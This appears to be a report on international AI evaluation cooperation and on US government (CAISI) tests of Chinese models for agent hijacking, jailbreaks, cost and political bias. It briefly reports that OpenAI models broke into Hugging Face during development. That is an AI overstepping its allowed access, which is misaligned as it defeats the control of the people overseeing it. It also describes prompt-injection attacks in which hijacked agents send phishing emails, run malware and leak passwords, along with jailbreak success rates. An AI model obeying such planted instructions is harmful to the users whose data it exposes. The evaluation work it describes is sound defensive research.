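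At a December 2025 meeting hosted by CAISI in San Diego, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Membership stayed the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reported that Britain had become coordinator, and attributed the new focus to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the US administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name, though neither government gave that as the reason.

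Since then the Network has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. Members couldn't agree on what evaluators should withhold, because a full description of a method can help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

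Canada's institute proposed an answer in July, when the Network met in Seoul. It argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers and the details of successful jailbreaks. At the same time, the Network finished its first full guide to best practice, written for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide includes advice on elicitation, a subject Adan and colleagues had expected institutes to be cautious about. The guide is public, so Chinese evaluators can use it as easily as British ones, though they still have no say in what goes into it.

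CAISI has influenced this guidance more than its absence from the joint tests suggests. The points of agreement reflect many of its efforts, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and the Seoul guide builds on a NIST document. NIST also says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". These aims are quite different from the 2024 mission statement's reference to AI that benefits all of humanity, and they make an invitation to China hard to imagine while the United States has a say.

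CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared this could soften CAISI's findings, while others hoped it would bring more money. CAISI's budget was still $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's.

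By November it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This time almost nothing but the name changed. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats Lutnick's nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

By early December the centre was publishing guidance again. NIST listed a new set of practices for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during that stage of development that summer.

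## The AI Action Plan and the government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The aims behind AISI's new name go back to Trump's first week in office. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Without that requirement, officials depended more on what companies chose to tell them, which limited what the government could share.

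Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made dominance in AI the goal and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), the plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

### Sharing in the AI Action Plan

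Most of the plan is about deregulation, data centres and exports. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, quotes the plan's opening premise: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". On that premise, countries compete to set safety standards as well as negotiate them.

The administration applied this thinking to international organisations, promising to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies", as a news agency report on SpaceDaily noted. The AI Action Plan said that bodies such as the United Nations and the G20 had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. American diplomats were to promote innovation and American values in these bodies. NIST later explained CAISI's work in the Network in the same way.

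Under the plan, CAISI would study Chinese models for backdoors, censorship and Communist Party talking points rather than discuss the models with their makers. The plan also argues that adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers as the best American ones. That could be a reason to warn China, since American laboratories would usually find a danger first, but the administration used it only to argue that the government should understand the danger early.

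The plan treated allies mainly as customers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page describes turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance", whose members would adopt American hardware, AI systems and standards. The same passage warns against letting adversaries free-ride on American innovation and investment. It doesn't mention safety research, but the complaint would apply quite well to sharing a testing method that also improves models, like the elicitation techniques that worried Bucknall and colleagues.

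The most generous sharing provisions were domestic. Computer Weekly reported that the administration proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre at the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres let companies in an industry warn each other about attacks. Federal agencies would also tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities. If the California laboratory from the earlier example found its jailbreak under this system, American banks and power companies could hear about it within days, but Chinese hospitals would hear only if somebody published it or decided separately to tell them.

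The plan neither proposes nor rules out talks with China or warnings to any rival about an AI incident. Officials could therefore agree to the incident channel in 2026 without formally withdrawing any part of the plan, though they had to go against much of its spirit.

### China's proposals of July 2025

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* noted. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

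The Chinese government wanted international coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency, through a consensus-based framework centered on the United Nations (PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*). On paper, Beijing was asking for several of the exchanges that Washington had planned only for Americans. As in Geneva, it preferred to work through the UN, where China has more support than in groups of American allies.

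The proposal committed China to very little. Its general call for coordinated incident response doesn't oblige a Chinese laboratory to report an accident, and Beijing could cite another of the plan's principles, respect for national sovereignty, to avoid answering awkward questions. But the proposal does show that the subject of the 2026 incident channel was already on China's agenda when it wasn't yet on the United States'.

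### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose open-weight model R1 became popular worldwide in January 2025. On September 30, CAISI published its evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

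CAISI tested the models' performance on problems in hacking, software engineering, science, general knowledge and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the best DeepSeek model and three of the American models. CAISI reprinted these percentages that December when it evaluated another Chinese model.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
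| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
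| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests, by a large margin in hacking. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science test and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group, on everything except hacking.

CAISI measured cost by the expense of finishing a task, not by the price per token (the fragments of text by which companies bill). A model that charges $1 per million tokens but needs three million for a job costs more than one that charges $2 and needs one million. CAISI compared V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, which performed at a similar level, and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. CryptoRank pointed out that the comparison used the companies' prices for online access, although people can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that DeepSeek had since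 cut its prices by more than half. The 35% figure was a fair measurement of one pairing in one month, but a poor basis for saying that DeepSeek's models cost more in general.

The agent hijacking tests measured whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the outside emails, websites or code they read. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI explained in earlier work that AgentDojo simulates settings such as workplaces and bank accounts and gives the agent tools to work in them. A tester might ask the agent to summarise the day's emails, plant an instruction in one of them to send the user's password to a stranger, and record whether the agent follows the instruction.

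Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on GPT-5 and Opus 4. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A twelvefold ratio can make a small risk look large, but the absolute rates were high in at least some tests. In one set of attempts, V3.1 sent phishing emails 48% of the time and the leading American model never did, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

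CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Earlier work supports this result. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded every time with R1 and 26% of the time with OpenAI's o1 (SecurityWeek).

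For its last set of tests, CAISI wrote 190 open questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, though the rates were still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 went along with them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. These results matter to anyone who relies on a model for news or history, but they don't measure whether it will help an attacker.

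### Lutnick's version

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and said the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical report was more careful. It described its findings as preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations and said it was not judging which models were better overall, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

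The scores support the phrase "trailing far behind" only for hacking and, to a lesser degree, software engineering. The security results support a warning that a business shouldn't let an agent built on one of these models read untrusted emails and handle passwords without extra protection. That warning is narrower and more useful than one about foreign AI in general, which the results don't support because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company.

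The hawkish think tank FDD (2025) discussed the evaluation alongside allegations that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and noted that these allegations were unproven. A supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) said CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

### The critics and the replies to them

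Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a political hit piece. Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so he has a stake in the argument, and he overstates parts of it, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

Hartford complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama, and suggested that open models generally have weaker safeguards than closed ones. CAISI had included one other open model, gpt-oss. According to the full report, it resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, and it resisted the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek. So a developer can release open weights with much better safeguards than DeepSeek's. But Hartford's criticism was fair in the case of Llama. In Cisco's test, 96% of the attacks worked on Llama 3.1 405B, almost as many as on R1. Because CAISI tested only one American open-weight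 model, its evaluation made weak safeguards look more specific to Chinese developers than they were, since some American developers had the same problem.

Hartford's second complaint was that NIST blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends prompts to servers in China, and downloading the weights to run at home, which sends nothing to DeepSeek. He accused NIST of doing this by counting downloads while warning about national security, and he correctly noted that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Lutnick's talk of adversaries controlling AI encouraged this confusion.

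CAISI tested downloaded weights, so the hijacking results don't depend on Chinese servers. A person can run R1-0528 on a computer in the United States, give it access to their email, and have their password stolen by an attacker who is also in the United States. Someone following Hartford's advice to watch the network traffic would see nothing wrong until the attack began.

Testing the weights also misses any filters that DeepSeek may add to its own service. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that such filters didn't help much in 2026, since a publicly known jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model still worked on its successor.

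It is harder to answer the objection that a competitor's government was the judge. CAISI's parent department also promotes American exports and restricts chip sales to China, and Lutnick had publicly declared a winner. Hartford also objected to private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check, and to testing for Chinese bias without testing American models for American bias. Keeping some tests private is reasonable because it prevents developers from training their models on the answers, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests. The jailbreaking result is therefore fairly hard to dismiss as biased, but readers have to take the scoring of the political questions largely on trust.

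### Did CAISI share safety information with China?

Publishing the evaluation did, in one sense, share safety information with a rival, because DeepSeek's engineers could read the test results as easily as anyone in Washington. They learned which of their models was the least bad and how it compared with OpenAI's. The American side gave away little, because the main attacks were already public and it didn't release its private tests. Withholding those tests also limited the value to DeepSeek, whose engineers couldn't use them to check whether a repair had worked.

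Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker and allow time for a fix before publishing it. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any notice to DeepSeek, and nobody appears to have reported that it gave any. DeepSeek couldn't have fixed the copies already downloaded, but it could have used advance notice to strengthen the next version. American developers with CAISI agreements could learn of flaws in their models before release.

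The government wrote its evaluation of DeepSeek for people deciding whether to use Chinese models. DeepSeek learned about its flaws as a by-product of this warning to its customers. The evaluation did, in effect, share safety information with a rival, but Chinese officials could not tell from it whether Washington would warn them of a flaw in an American model.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

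CAISI's next report, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models. It repeated the political test with more questions and in four languages. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an American who tried it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

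In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a clearer method. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which addresses the suspicion that it might pick the tests DeepSeek failed. It combined the scores using a model from educational testing, in which each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

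V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4's odds. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated that China was eight months behind. The gap varied widely between tests. On one mathematics test V4 scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, while on a hacking test V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

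The cost finding reversed with V4, which was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI listed this among its key findings. DeepSeek's own figures had made V4 look about as good as American models only two months old, but CAISI disputed that by showing which tests DeepSeek had left out. Members of Congress cited the evaluation in a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), along with a news report that the White House had reined in the centre.

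Two months later, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Beijing company. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, about level with an American model from six months earlier. It was also considerably more secure than CAISI had found DeepSeek's models to be. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, choosing the best for each situation, and none succeeded. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models.

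GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. CAISI warned that anyone running an open-weight model could remove its safeguards. CAISI also said that it had tested downloaded weights and that results from the developers' own services might differ. Hartford had accused NIST of blurring the distinction between the two.

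The 2026 reports are much more neutral in tone than Lutnick's announcement, and neither includes a test for political censorship. Some of the contrast is between an announcement and a report, since the 2025 technical report was also fairly restrained. Still, a government office that wanted only to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to have published findings that one of them was cheaper and another had become hard to hijack.

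In July 2026 CAISI also worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to test the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI seems to have had no such contact with the Chinese developers, since its report on GLM-5.2 lists only its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources.
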